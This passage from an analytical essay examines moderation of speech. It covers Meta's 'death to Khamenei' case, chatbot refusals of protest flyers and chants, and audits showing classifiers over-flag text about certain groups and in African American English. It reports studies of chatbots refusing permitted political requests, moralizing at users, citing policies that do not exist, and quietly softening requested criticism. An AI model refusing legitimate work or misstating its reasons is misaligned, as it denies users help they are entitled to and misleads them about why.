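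Meta removed a user's post containing a Farsi slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei". Meta usually allowed "death to" statements as expressions of anger, but not against people at high risk, such as heads of state. The user appealed, but Meta's automated system gave the appeal low priority and the company closed it without a review. Meta later restored the post as newsworthy but maintained that it broke the rule. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, concluded that the post was not a threat, because Farsi speakers commonly use the slogan to mean "down with Khamenei". By then the user had already served a 30-day ban on posting in groups.

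Fisher and Howard think Meta and the Board both confused the question of which illocutionary act the user performed (threatening Khamenei or criticizing him) with the question of whether the post was likely to get anyone hurt.

A rule based only on effects would require predictions that platforms can't reliably make. It would also make what speakers can say depend on how their worst listeners might react. Fisher and Howard imagine a celebrity who posts something everyone understands as mere criticism, but whose most fanatical fans will try to harm anyone the celebrity disagrees with. Under an effects-only rule, the fans' behavior would be a reason to remove the post. The same rule could allow a sincere call to kill Khamenei at a given time and place if its author had no followers able to act on it.

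A rule based only on the act avoids both results but doesn't settle cases where the act is unclear. Fisher and Howard therefore propose that platforms leave up legitimate acts such as criticism, remove illegitimate ones such as threats, and weigh likely effects only when a post could reasonably be either. Fisher and Howard judge the act by what a reasonable audience would take the speaker to be doing, given the language, the speaker and the context.

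Under this approach, Marta's post clearly stays up because reporting abuse is legitimate, even if the slur she quotes upsets some readers. The approach also implies that engineers should not let a classifier blend signals about a post's effects, such as how fast it is spreading, with signals about its meaning.

The reasonable audience is the difficult part of this test, as the "competent hearer" was in Jacobson's account of warnings. If the moderators who decide what is reasonable share the foreman's assumptions about immigrants, the test will confirm their misreading. The Board read the Iranian user correctly only after hearing from people who knew the language and the politics.

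Fisher and Howard also place a duty on speakers to clarify ambiguous words when the risk is serious, as when Donald Trump told his supporters to "fight like hell". That is a fair demand to make of a president, but someone whose clarifications the classifier also flags cannot meet it, whatever words they choose. Fisher and Howard expect that users can typically restate a removed post more clearly, but that assumption needs testing for marginalized speakers.

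### A flyer the assistant will not write

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer for a protest against the king of Thailand, citing Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. The researchers had sent their requests from an Australian internet address, so a Thai student in Australia could meet the same refusal. On average, the ten models tested refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems when the target was a repressive government or its leader, and 14% otherwise.

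The refusal by itself denies the student help but does not silence her. She can still write the flyer, print it and hand it out, and passers-by will recognize it as a protest. No rule has made her words void. If the chatbot counts as a hearer, it has understood her request, since it turned down exactly what she asked for. Testimonial injustice would be at issue only if the answer depended on who seemed to be asking. *Refusal as silence* (2026) investigates that possibility for models that handle images as well as text.

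Opponents of the silencing charge can argue that a human ghostwriter who turns down a job, even for a silly reason, doesn't silence the client, because nobody is entitled to a ghostwriter. The right to free speech has traditionally protected people from interference without giving them a claim on other people's work. Brown notes that chatbot users remain free to ask whatever they like, and that restrictions affect only the responses they get.

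A chatbot may also not be a hearer at all. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz give reasons to think that chatbots are not the kind of linguistic or moral agents that can apologize. If a chatbot can't listen either, its refusal doesn't withhold uptake from the speaker.

The company, unlike the model, clearly has interests in speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression protected by the First Amendment. Brown thinks the same reasoning arguably covers an AI company that stops its chatbot from producing certain text. A law that forced the company to supply the flyer might then compel it to speak.

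The user who is refused is not always the weaker party. Gizmodo's *I Asked AI to Create a Pro-ICE Chant* reported that ChatGPT and Claude wrote chants against ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, then declined to write slogans supporting its crackdowns. If every refusal silences someone, supporters of a powerful federal agency have the same complaint as the Thai student.

These objections defeat the claim that one refusal silences one user. The refused user has a better complaint as a listener, because free expression is often taken to include a right to seek and receive information. Brown discusses *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court acknowledged that denying a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel affected Americans who wanted to hear him. The right to receive information would help the student more if she had asked how Thailand's laws work instead of requesting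 a draft. It also primarily restrains governments, not companies.

The appeal to corporate speech is weaker than the other objections. A legal right to refuse doesn't settle whether refusals silence anyone, just as a newspaper's right to choose which letters it prints doesn't show that it chooses fairly. Under the usual American test, conduct also counts as expressive only if its audience would recognize a message in it, and Brown doubts that users see a message in every guardrail. Fisher and Howard add that social media companies can take on moral obligations through their own commitments. Meta has named "voice" as a paramount value, so it can wrong users by removing legitimate speech even if the law allows the removal.

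### Where the ghostwriter comparison breaks down

A client turned down by one ghostwriter can write the speech herself or hire someone else, but not every chatbot user can do so easily. A refusal may delay a fluent writer with access to several chatbots by a few minutes, while someone who is writing in a third language, or who can't type for long, may never finish the flyer. *Silenced by Design* raises the case of a journalist or student whose organization licenses only Microsoft products.

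Refusals may matter most to people who live under unjust rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked chatbots for help breaking rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Given the same prompt, one model offered useful advice and another refused. The models often discussed what was wrong with a rule but still declined to help.

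Users' dependence on a model would support the charge of silencing if people who were refused help published less, or later, than similar people who got it. A count of refusals can't show this, because some users will switch to another model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) study this kind of choice in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, using data from a site where people compare answers from paired models, and note that refusals can affect which model people use.

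Switching assistants helps only if the next one behaves differently. Suppose four assistants each refuse requests for criticism of repressive governments at the Board's average rate of 34%. If their refusals were independent, all four would refuse the same request about 1.3% of the time (0.34⁴). If they always refused the same requests, the figure would be 34%. Whether assistants refuse the same requests can therefore matter more than how often any one of them refuses.

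In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use to clean training text and three guardrails that suppress text in deployed systems. Across systems, they found significant over-flagging of sentences mentioning transgender people, women and Central Americans. Text about these groups can therefore be removed from both a model's training data and its output. But the audit tested sentences about the groups taken from the web, not requests from their members.

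However, a request that one chatbot refuses may still succeed with another chatbot, on another try, or after a policy change. Google's and Meta's chatbots wrote the ICE chant that ChatGPT and Claude refused. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent image-editing requests five times each under identical conditions and found that a model could refuse on one try and comply on another. Researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, complained in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024) that major chatbots' policies fell short of United Nations standards. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reported greater openness in some models by April 2025. A convincing test of whether refusals silence a group would send the same request, in several wordings and on several tries, to every assistant its members can realistically use.

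Declining a request politely also differs from accusing the user of wrongdoing. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbot refusals tend to open with an apology and then move to moral judgment, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. They found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, which puts the responsibility on the user, while only 6% cited company policy, which puts it on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

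Moral judgment may suit someone who asks how to stab a person, but it suits a protester much less. In the Oversight Board's study, one of Claude Opus 4's refusals included, as part of the reason, that material criticizing governments could be "inflammatory or escalate tension". This treats a protest as a provocation, much as the hate label treated Marta's report as an attack. Even if the model is not a hearer, the student is, and she may come to see her own protest as improper and drop it, which would be a form of smothering. Li and colleagues did not test how users react, so their results can't show that this happens. An experiment could give one group a neutral refusal and another group a moralizing version of it, then count how many in each group write the flyer themselves.

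Users also have trouble finding out why an assistant refused. In the Board's tests, models sometimes cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. As far as the Board could tell, no such policies existed. A model's account of its own behavior is unreliable, so the student can't know whether a law, a company rule or an accident of training caused the refusal. The real policies are opaque and change often, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for tracking refusals over time on more than 400 social issues.

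The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. A lack of notice doesn't silence anyone by itself, but it makes every other problem harder to get around. The worst case is a soft refusal, in which the assistant writes the flyer but tones down the criticism without saying so. The student may hand it out without knowing that she could have had a more critical one. This is the chatbot equivalent of hidden moderation, and to expose it, someone would have to compare flyers about different governments written from otherwise identical requests.

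### Equal participation instead of civility

Golunova argues that AI filters fail to deal properly with misogyny and often wrongly restrict women's lawful replies to it, so a woman may receive abuse and have her reply restricted. Platforms increasingly present AI moderation as a way to include people whom abuse would otherwise drive out, but Golunova rejects this account for women. Her article is a critique based on feminist theory and earlier studies, and it doesn't measure how often both things happen to the same person.

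Some feminist critics trace these failures to the goal of civil conversation. They argue that white, middle-class men largely set the standard of civility, and that protest movements from the suffragettes onward have needed to be rude to be heard. A filter that scores tone will flag an activist for swearing but miss politely worded bigotry. These critics want moderation to aim instead at participatory parity, the philosopher Nancy Fraser's term for people's ability to take part in social life as peers.

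Under that aim, moderators would consider who is speaking to whom. They would treat a migrant activist's insult to a nationalist politician differently from an insult by the politician's supporters to a migrant. Companies would also stop treating all errors as equal, since deleting a protest group's page the night before a march does more damage than deleting it when no event is planned.

Parity goes further than Fisher and Howard's approach, which considers what a speaker is doing but not how much power her group has. Both approaches would keep Marta's report. They would probably differ on a polite post arguing that immigrants don't belong on building sites. Fisher and Howard's approach protects the post if a reasonable audience would take it as an opinion, while parity could justify removing it if such posts push immigrants out of the discussion. But the platform would then again be removing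 speech for its predicted effects, which Fisher and Howard object to because those effects are uncertain.

Parity also requires a platform to know who its users are. Software that guesses race or gender makes harmful mistakes, people can lie when they declare their own identity, and a list of dissidents is dangerous in a repressive state. Supporters of parity acknowledge these risks.

One advantage of the approach is that it names an outcome researchers can measure. After a platform changes its rules, they can count how many members of a targeted group post, get replies and stay, and compare those figures with everyone else's. If the platform kept more angry posts up but the people it meant to include still left, the policy would have failed by its own standard.

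## Tests of classifiers on text that names a group

Platforms seldom release records showing whose posts they remove, so most evidence of over-flagging comes from outside tests. Researchers collect texts that people have labeled as acceptable, note which group each one mentions, and run them all through a classifier. Every flag counts as a false positive, so they can compare false positive rates across groups. Anyone with an account can run such a test. But the labels may be wrong, and the rates for text that mentions a group may differ from the rates for text written by its members.

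### How "gay" became a warning sign

Early evidence came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. Its classifier, Perspective, scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw trained it on comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles. In 2018, Dixon, Li and colleagues showed in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that Perspective gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

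To test whether the identity word was responsible, they built about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by putting different identity words into the same short templates. Two sentences from one template differ only in the word for the group, so any gap between their scores must come from that word.

The cause was skewed training data. Suppose that 10% of all training comments are toxic, but 600 of the 1,000 comments containing "gay" are. A classifier that guessed "toxic" whenever "gay" appeared would be right 60% of the time. Other words in a longer comment can outweigh "gay", but "I am a gay man" contains little else that could lower the score.

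Accurate labels don't prevent these false positives. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the Jigsaw team had checked the human raters' labels before users discovered the false positives. A second check showed that most training comments with words for race, religion or gender were labeled "toxic".

Jigsaw responded by adding acceptable comments that contained the same words, which Google's *3 ways to help mitigate bias toward LGBTQ+ people in machine learning* recommends to other developers. In its example, adding 5,000 acceptable comments with the word "gay" would lower the share of comments with that word that are toxic from 60% to 10%, and the word would no longer predict toxicity. But engineers have to think of each word in advance, and the remedy doesn't help a story that gets a high score for some other reason.

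### Five services and nine groups

Proebsting and colleagues applied this kind of test to five services that developers can use to filter chatbots. Four were Perspective, the moderation services from Google Cloud and OpenAI, and Llama Guard, a Meta model for screening chatbot conversations. The fifth was Anthropic's chatbot Claude, given a prompt from Anthropic that tells it to answer ALLOW or BLOCK.

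Proebsting and colleagues used about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones, including film plots, television summaries and a test set from OpenAI. Human raters had labeled the comments. The researchers counted a plot as acceptable if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for young teenagers. This is cautious because a summary is usually milder than the film.

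Their measure divides a group's false positive rate by the rate for all acceptable text. Claude's overall rate on the longer texts was a little over 8%, and its ratio for text about men was 2.96. Multiplying the two gives 24.7%, so Claude blocked about a quarter of the acceptable texts about men, 113 in all. OpenAI's ratio for men was higher, at 5.05, but it flagged a smaller share of these texts, roughly 15%, because its overall rate was only about 3%.

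The table gives the ratios for the three services that return a yes-or-no flag.

| Text about | OpenAI, comments | OpenAI, longer texts | Llama Guard, comments | Llama Guard, longer texts | Claude, comments | Claude, longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| White people | 2.04 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
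| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.28 |

Differences in social power explain only some of these figures. Comments about women, LGBT people and non-Christian religions had a higher ratio than comments about men, straight people and Christians, though some of the gaps are tiny. Race was an exception, since Claude blocked about 12,400 of 19,600 acceptable comments about white people in the largest dataset. On the longer texts, all three services over-flagged text about men more than text about women.

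The most consistent result is that services treat acceptable text about non-Christian religions more harshly. Proebsting and colleagues found this for every service, as either more flags or higher scores, in a regression that held constant the other groups a text mentioned, its length and any slurs or slang. OpenAI's filter also over-flagged longer texts about straight people and Christians, the two exceptions noted earlier, and Google's filter gave text about Christians higher scores.

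These results depend partly on how Proebsting and colleagues decided what a text was about. They counted films about kings, princes, brothers and fathers as related to men. For women, they used a list of films in which two named women discuss something other than a man. Of the 50 longer texts they read that Claude had wrongly blocked, 32 involved violence, and films about kings may contain more killing.

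For some of the other texts, the researchers used word lists, and the list for men includes several common swear words, so a post full of swearing could count as text about men. Swearing can't be the whole explanation, because in the regression every service except Google's over-flagged text about men even with slurs and slang held constant. Some samples are very small. In one set of television summaries, Christian text got a ratio of 78 because OpenAI's filter flagged a single summary.

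The services also tended to flag disability text for self-harm, text about both straight and LGBT people for sexual content, and non-Christian text for hate. The pattern for disability text fits the case of the disabled novelist and the crisis line.

Google's scores are harder to interpret because its categories include ordinary topics such as "Health" and "Religion & Belief". A high score in one of these may only mean that the classifier correctly recognized that a film about Islam is about religion. That score would get the film's plot blocked only if a developer chose to block religion as a topic. Proebsting and colleagues used each text's highest score in any category, which probably inflates Google's ratio of 3.58 for longer texts about non-Christian religions.

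Perspective did best, and its worst ratios were 1.58 for comments about LGBT people and 1.22 for longer texts about men. Jigsaw had worked on the problem for years, and Proebsting and colleagues conclude that other companies could reduce it too. The evidence for that is encouraging but incomplete. Perspective returns scores instead of flags, so its ratios compare median scores, which can triple from 0.02 to 0.06 without any text crossing a threshold. On Jigsaw's own template sentences, the median for LGBT text was still 3.6 times the overall median.

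OpenAI had trained its filter on sentences like these templates, and the filter wrongly flagged almost none of them for most groups. The exceptions were sentences about LGBT and straight people. The LGBT ratio of 3.59 came from only 79 flags among roughly 7,400 acceptable sentences, or about 1%.

### False alarms and missed hate

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured missed hate speech as well as wrongful flags. Between March and August 2024, the team sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Half the texts in each of the four datasets were hateful.

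Two of the datasets show how much the result depends on the text. ToxiGen is largely machine-written sentences with implicit hate, such as one that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. HateXplain contains short posts by real people in much cruder language.

| Service | ToxiGen: acceptable text flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | HateXplain: acceptable text flagged | HateXplain: hate missed |
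|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Perspective flagged almost none of the acceptable ToxiGen sentences, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones, partly because of the threshold used. Given one hateful and one acceptable sentence picked at random, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch much more of the hate but also produce more false positives. Hartmann and colleagues criticize most of the providers for giving customers little or no guidance on where to set the threshold.

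Identity words help explain both errors. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing neutral words for marginalized groups had a hate label, rising to 97% for words such as "Muslim" and "Islam". A classifier trained on these sentences could flag every mention of Muslims and almost always be right on similar posts, while wrongly flagging nearly every Muslim who mentions their religion in an ordinary way.

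Hartmann and colleagues tested the commercial services for this fault by swapping 34 pairs of words in otherwise identical sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Muslims and Jews also raised scores on several services.

But words for Latino people usually produced lower scores than "white". Across the five services, "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33 and "Being Asian is fun" averaged 0.21. These sentences contain no argument, so heated arguments about race aren't the only cause of over-flagging of text about white people.

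Moderation services are more likely to miss hate that avoids the usual names for a group. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the hateful texts that each service had missed and found that unfamiliar or indirect names for the target accounted for 15% of Amazon's misses. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave" also lowered scores. The services often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, and implicit hate against LGBTQ people.

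Google's service had the most extreme result, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 sentences were acceptable, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. Hartmann and colleagues list "Religion & Belief" among the Google categories they collected, so topic labels may also explain some of this result.

They also masked words in the misclassified texts to find which ones had caused the mistakes, and used the changes in score to calculate each word's average contribution. Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts alongside these results. Counterspeech, which answers or condemns hate and often quotes it, made up between 6% and 9% of each service's sample. Marta's post quoting the foreman's slur would count as counterspeech. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt, made up 10% of OpenAI's sample and none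 of Google's or Perspective's.

Those percentages are shares of the mistakes, so they don't measure how often a service flags counterspeech or reclaimed slurs. Perspective's 0% could mean that it handles reclaimed slurs well or that the datasets contain few of them. Measuring the error rate requires a collection of such posts, preferably labeled by people who use the words, as in the studies in the next section.

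### Different systems, different verdicts

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether a speaker's chances of being moderated depend on which system a platform uses. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. Some of the hateful sentences also called for harm. They scored the sentences with Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

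The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service. For attacks on "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. The systems agreed more closely about attacks based on race, gender or sexual orientation than about attacks based on class or education.

These gaps in scores probably overstate the gaps in decisions. A score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in two systems, and Perspective measures toxicity, which Fasching and Lelkes treated as a measure of hate. The systems also flag text at different scores, which Fasching and Lelkes worked out to be about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral by comparing scores with flags. Proebsting and colleagues had found the same 0.40 threshold for OpenAI's hate category. OpenAI's average score for attacks on "woke people" was 0.42, barely above that threshold, so its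 service probably let many of the individual sentences through.

Most of the systems showed little of the error that Dixon and colleagues found when they scored the positive sentences. Their average score for sentences that praised a group without using a slur was below 0.02. Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged around 0.1, with especially high scores for praise of groups such as white nationalists. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99. That may count as a false positive under the test's rules, but it is not evidence that the system silences marginalized speakers.

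The systems disagreed about praise that contained a slur. Sentences that called a group "great people" but named it with an anti-Black slur scored from 0.86 to nearly 1 with Claude and below 0.15 with OpenAI's moderation service. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate. But a Black comedian or a racist could write one, and a test sentence has no author whose identity could settle whether it is hateful. Neither approach would distinguish the two speakers, so Claude's would block the comedian along with the racist and OpenAI's would allow both.

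Large platforms don't say whether they use any of these systems. Fasching considers it "highly likely" that they use these or similar ones, or are seriously considering them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### From test texts to speakers

The firmest conclusion from the word-swapping tests is that naming certain groups can raise a score when nothing else in the sentence changes. Members of these groups who write about their own lives will use such words more often than most people, so it is reasonable to predict that some of their acceptable posts will be lost. The size of the loss depends on what else they write and how the platform acts on the score.

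The ratios from real comments are weaker evidence about speakers, because a comment about a group may come from its opponents. Among the acceptable comments that Claude wrongly blocked, Proebsting and colleagues quote one that argues sharia law is incompatible with American culture. Blocking it may raise the error rate for text about non-Christian religions, but it doesn't silence Muslims. They read 50 wrongly flagged comments for each service, and 35 of Claude's and 42 of OpenAI's were about politics. Many of the blocked texts may therefore be arguments about a group instead of accounts by its members.

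A more worrying case in the same audit is one of the longer texts that Claude blocked. It describes a law under which a eunuch who appeared in public "dressed or ornamented like a woman" could go to prison for two years. Blocking a description of persecution as if it were an attack is the same mistake the classifier made when it labeled Marta's report as hate, but one example can't show how common the mistake is.

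The labels are also open to dispute. Hartmann and colleagues read the supposed false positives and judged that 10% of OpenAI's and 13% of Perspective's were hateful. They were unsure about another 13% and 11%, respectively, and their two coders agreed only moderately with each other. If one accepts the researchers' view over that of the original raters, nearly a quarter of the two services' apparent mistakes may not be mistakes.

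These tests also go out of date quickly. Proebsting and colleagues, Hartmann and colleagues, and Fasching and Lelkes all tested models that companies have since replaced or may have changed without notice. Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers customers no direct help in moving to another service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn that Jigsaw changed the model over the years without numbering the versions, so researchers can't reproduce many results that relied on it. However, the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues still found over-flagging.

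Researchers usually send their test texts through an API, which lets one program use another, while most people use a chatbot through its website or app. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini both ways and found systematic differences in moderation. A low error rate for a group in an API test may therefore not hold when a member of that group types the same sentence into the website.

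## Studies of dialects and reclaimed words

Many training sets use labels from crowdworkers who see each post on its own and know nothing about its author. Studies of dialects and reclaimed slurs test whether other people, or the same crowdworkers given more information, would label the posts differently.

### Tweets in African American English

Many but not all Black Americans use African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two large sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for abuse. The more a tweet's wording resembled the dialect, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in one set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

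Classifiers trained on these labels showed the same pattern. Of the tweets that workers had considered inoffensive, one classifier marked as offensive 46.3% of those in the dialect and 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Google's Perspective classifier gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

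A tweet's wording is only a rough guide to its writer's race, so Sap and colleagues also used tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier labeled tweets by Black authors as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. This comes closer to showing how a classifier treats speakers from a group than a test on texts that only mention the group does.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five datasets and found similar gaps in all five between tweets in African American English and other tweets. The classifier with the widest gap marked 17.3% of the African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. It marked another 4.9% of the African American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 1.9% of the others.

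These gaps might exist only because people who write in the dialect use more words that workers find offensive no matter who writes them. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the n-word spelled with a final "a", the gap for hate speech reversed, with 57.8% of the dialect tweets and 64.5% of the others getting that label. Dialect tweets were still more likely to get the milder label "offensive". Most of the other gaps shrank but remained.

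Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much such words contribute to the 13.8-point gap in tweets flagged as either hateful or offensive. That spelling of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the dialect tweets and 0.15% of the others, and the b-word, a common insult for women, in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier flagged almost all of these tweets. Together, the two words can explain at most 3.3 points of the gap. Other swear words may explain more of it. Some of it could also reflect real differences in abuse, since nobody had independently labeled these tweets.

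Sap and colleagues also tested whether information about dialect or race changes how people label tweets. Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, one also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and one was instructed to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they were told to consider race.

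One line of extra information about the author changed the workers' ratings substantially. But three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that the labels depend on what workers know about the author, but it doesn't establish which labels are right.

### One sentence, two possible authors

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends even more on who wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues had found reclaimed slurs among OpenAI's mistakes but couldn't tell how often moderation services flag them. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues built a test for this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), using tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They took 109 tweets that used a slur without contempt and made eight versions of each tweet, each with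 a different slur.

Six gender-queer annotators judged the results, two to a text. They judged each text once assuming its author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author was an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if written by a member and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider.

Part of that difference came from the annotators' instructions, which defined a pejorative slur or a negative stereotype as harmful only if an outsider used it. The annotators still had to use judgment, and they were more lenient toward outsiders who quoted or discussed a slur. When they found a member's post harmful, the author was often using the slur against someone else.

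Dorn and colleagues then tested two classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. When the language models had no information about the author, annotators considered only 18% to 24% of the texts the models flagged to be harmful if written by a member of the group. If 15.5% of the texts were harmful, GPT-3.5 must have wrongly flagged roughly 80% of the acceptable ones, and LLaMA 2 roughly 70%.

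Stating in the prompt that a member of the group wrote the post didn't help LLaMA 2, but adding four worked examples with explanations did. By the same estimate, the false positive rate fell to about 22% for LLaMA 2 and about 37% for GPT-3.5. With the examples, however, GPT-3.5 caught 53% of harmful posts by outsiders, down from 80% when the prompt identified the author but included no examples.

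For 464 texts, the wording suggested that the author belonged to the group being discussed, as in a post that says "some of us" about the group. At most 19% of any model's flags on these texts were correct. This result looks worse than it is, because the published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. With so few harmful texts, even a good filter's flags would mostly be mistakes.

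The models relied heavily on which slur a tweet contained. Without context, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. These models are several generations old, and a current one may use context much better. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so the error rates apply to difficult cases and not to everything gender-queer people post.

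### Three communities that disagree among themselves

Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed on about 77% of the texts, but Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, give reasons to doubt that asking the right community is all a platform has to do. They studied three communities and one slur for each: LGBTQIA+ people and the f-word (an anti-gay slur), Black people and the n-word, and women and the b-word.

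The study recruited annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in AI. Twenty-one people finished the task, and everyone assigned to a given slur labeled the same 100 posts. For each post, they said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted and how it was used, such as in a quotation or sarcastically. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and if the author didn't.

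Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as random answers would. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high, but alpha never exceeded 0.33 for any question or word. The table gives the results for the two questions about reporting, with percentages calculated from the published counts of answers. The last two columns show how far Perspective's score was, on average, from the share of annotators who would report the post.

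| Word | Annotators | Would report: member / outsider | Agreement: member / outsider | Perspective's gap if author is a member | Perspective's gap if author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 6 | 29% / 56% | 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 9 | 41% / 56% | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 6 | 24% / 54% | 0.17 / −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

For the n-word and a Black author, an alpha of 0.17 means that two annotators picked at random would give the same answer about 70% of the time, compared with 63% if they answered randomly with the same share of "yes". For an outsider author, they would agree about 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

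Some of this disagreement came from missing information. One annotator connected a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" with Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some of the f-word posts were about cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog. Annotators also found it hard to tell whether a slur expressed pride or camaraderie, and to imagine how the slur in some posts could be reclaimed. They all gave the same answer about the type of reclamation for only 3% to 7% of posts, and in nearly all of those they agreed that the word wasn't reclaimed.

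Other disagreements would probably remain no matter how much context annotators had. In interviews with seven of the annotators, one trans person said they did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who aren't trans. Interviewees who had grown up hearing the b-word as an insult encountered friendlier uses later, in college and on social media. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it.

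Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word matched the annotators' views fairly well if every author was an outsider, but poorly if every author was Black. All of these posts scored at least 0.40. One used the word to exclaim that somebody had "DOUBLED DOWN", and its score was 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if its author were Black. The b-word was the exception, with scores slightly closer to the annotators' views of posts by women than of posts by outsiders.

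These gaps are rough. With six annotators, one person's answer changes the share by 17 percentage points, and the comparison treats Perspective's score for an "identity attack" as the probability that someone would report the post. The sample is also small and drawn from people who know AI well, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that it represents the three communities.

### Why no single label is right

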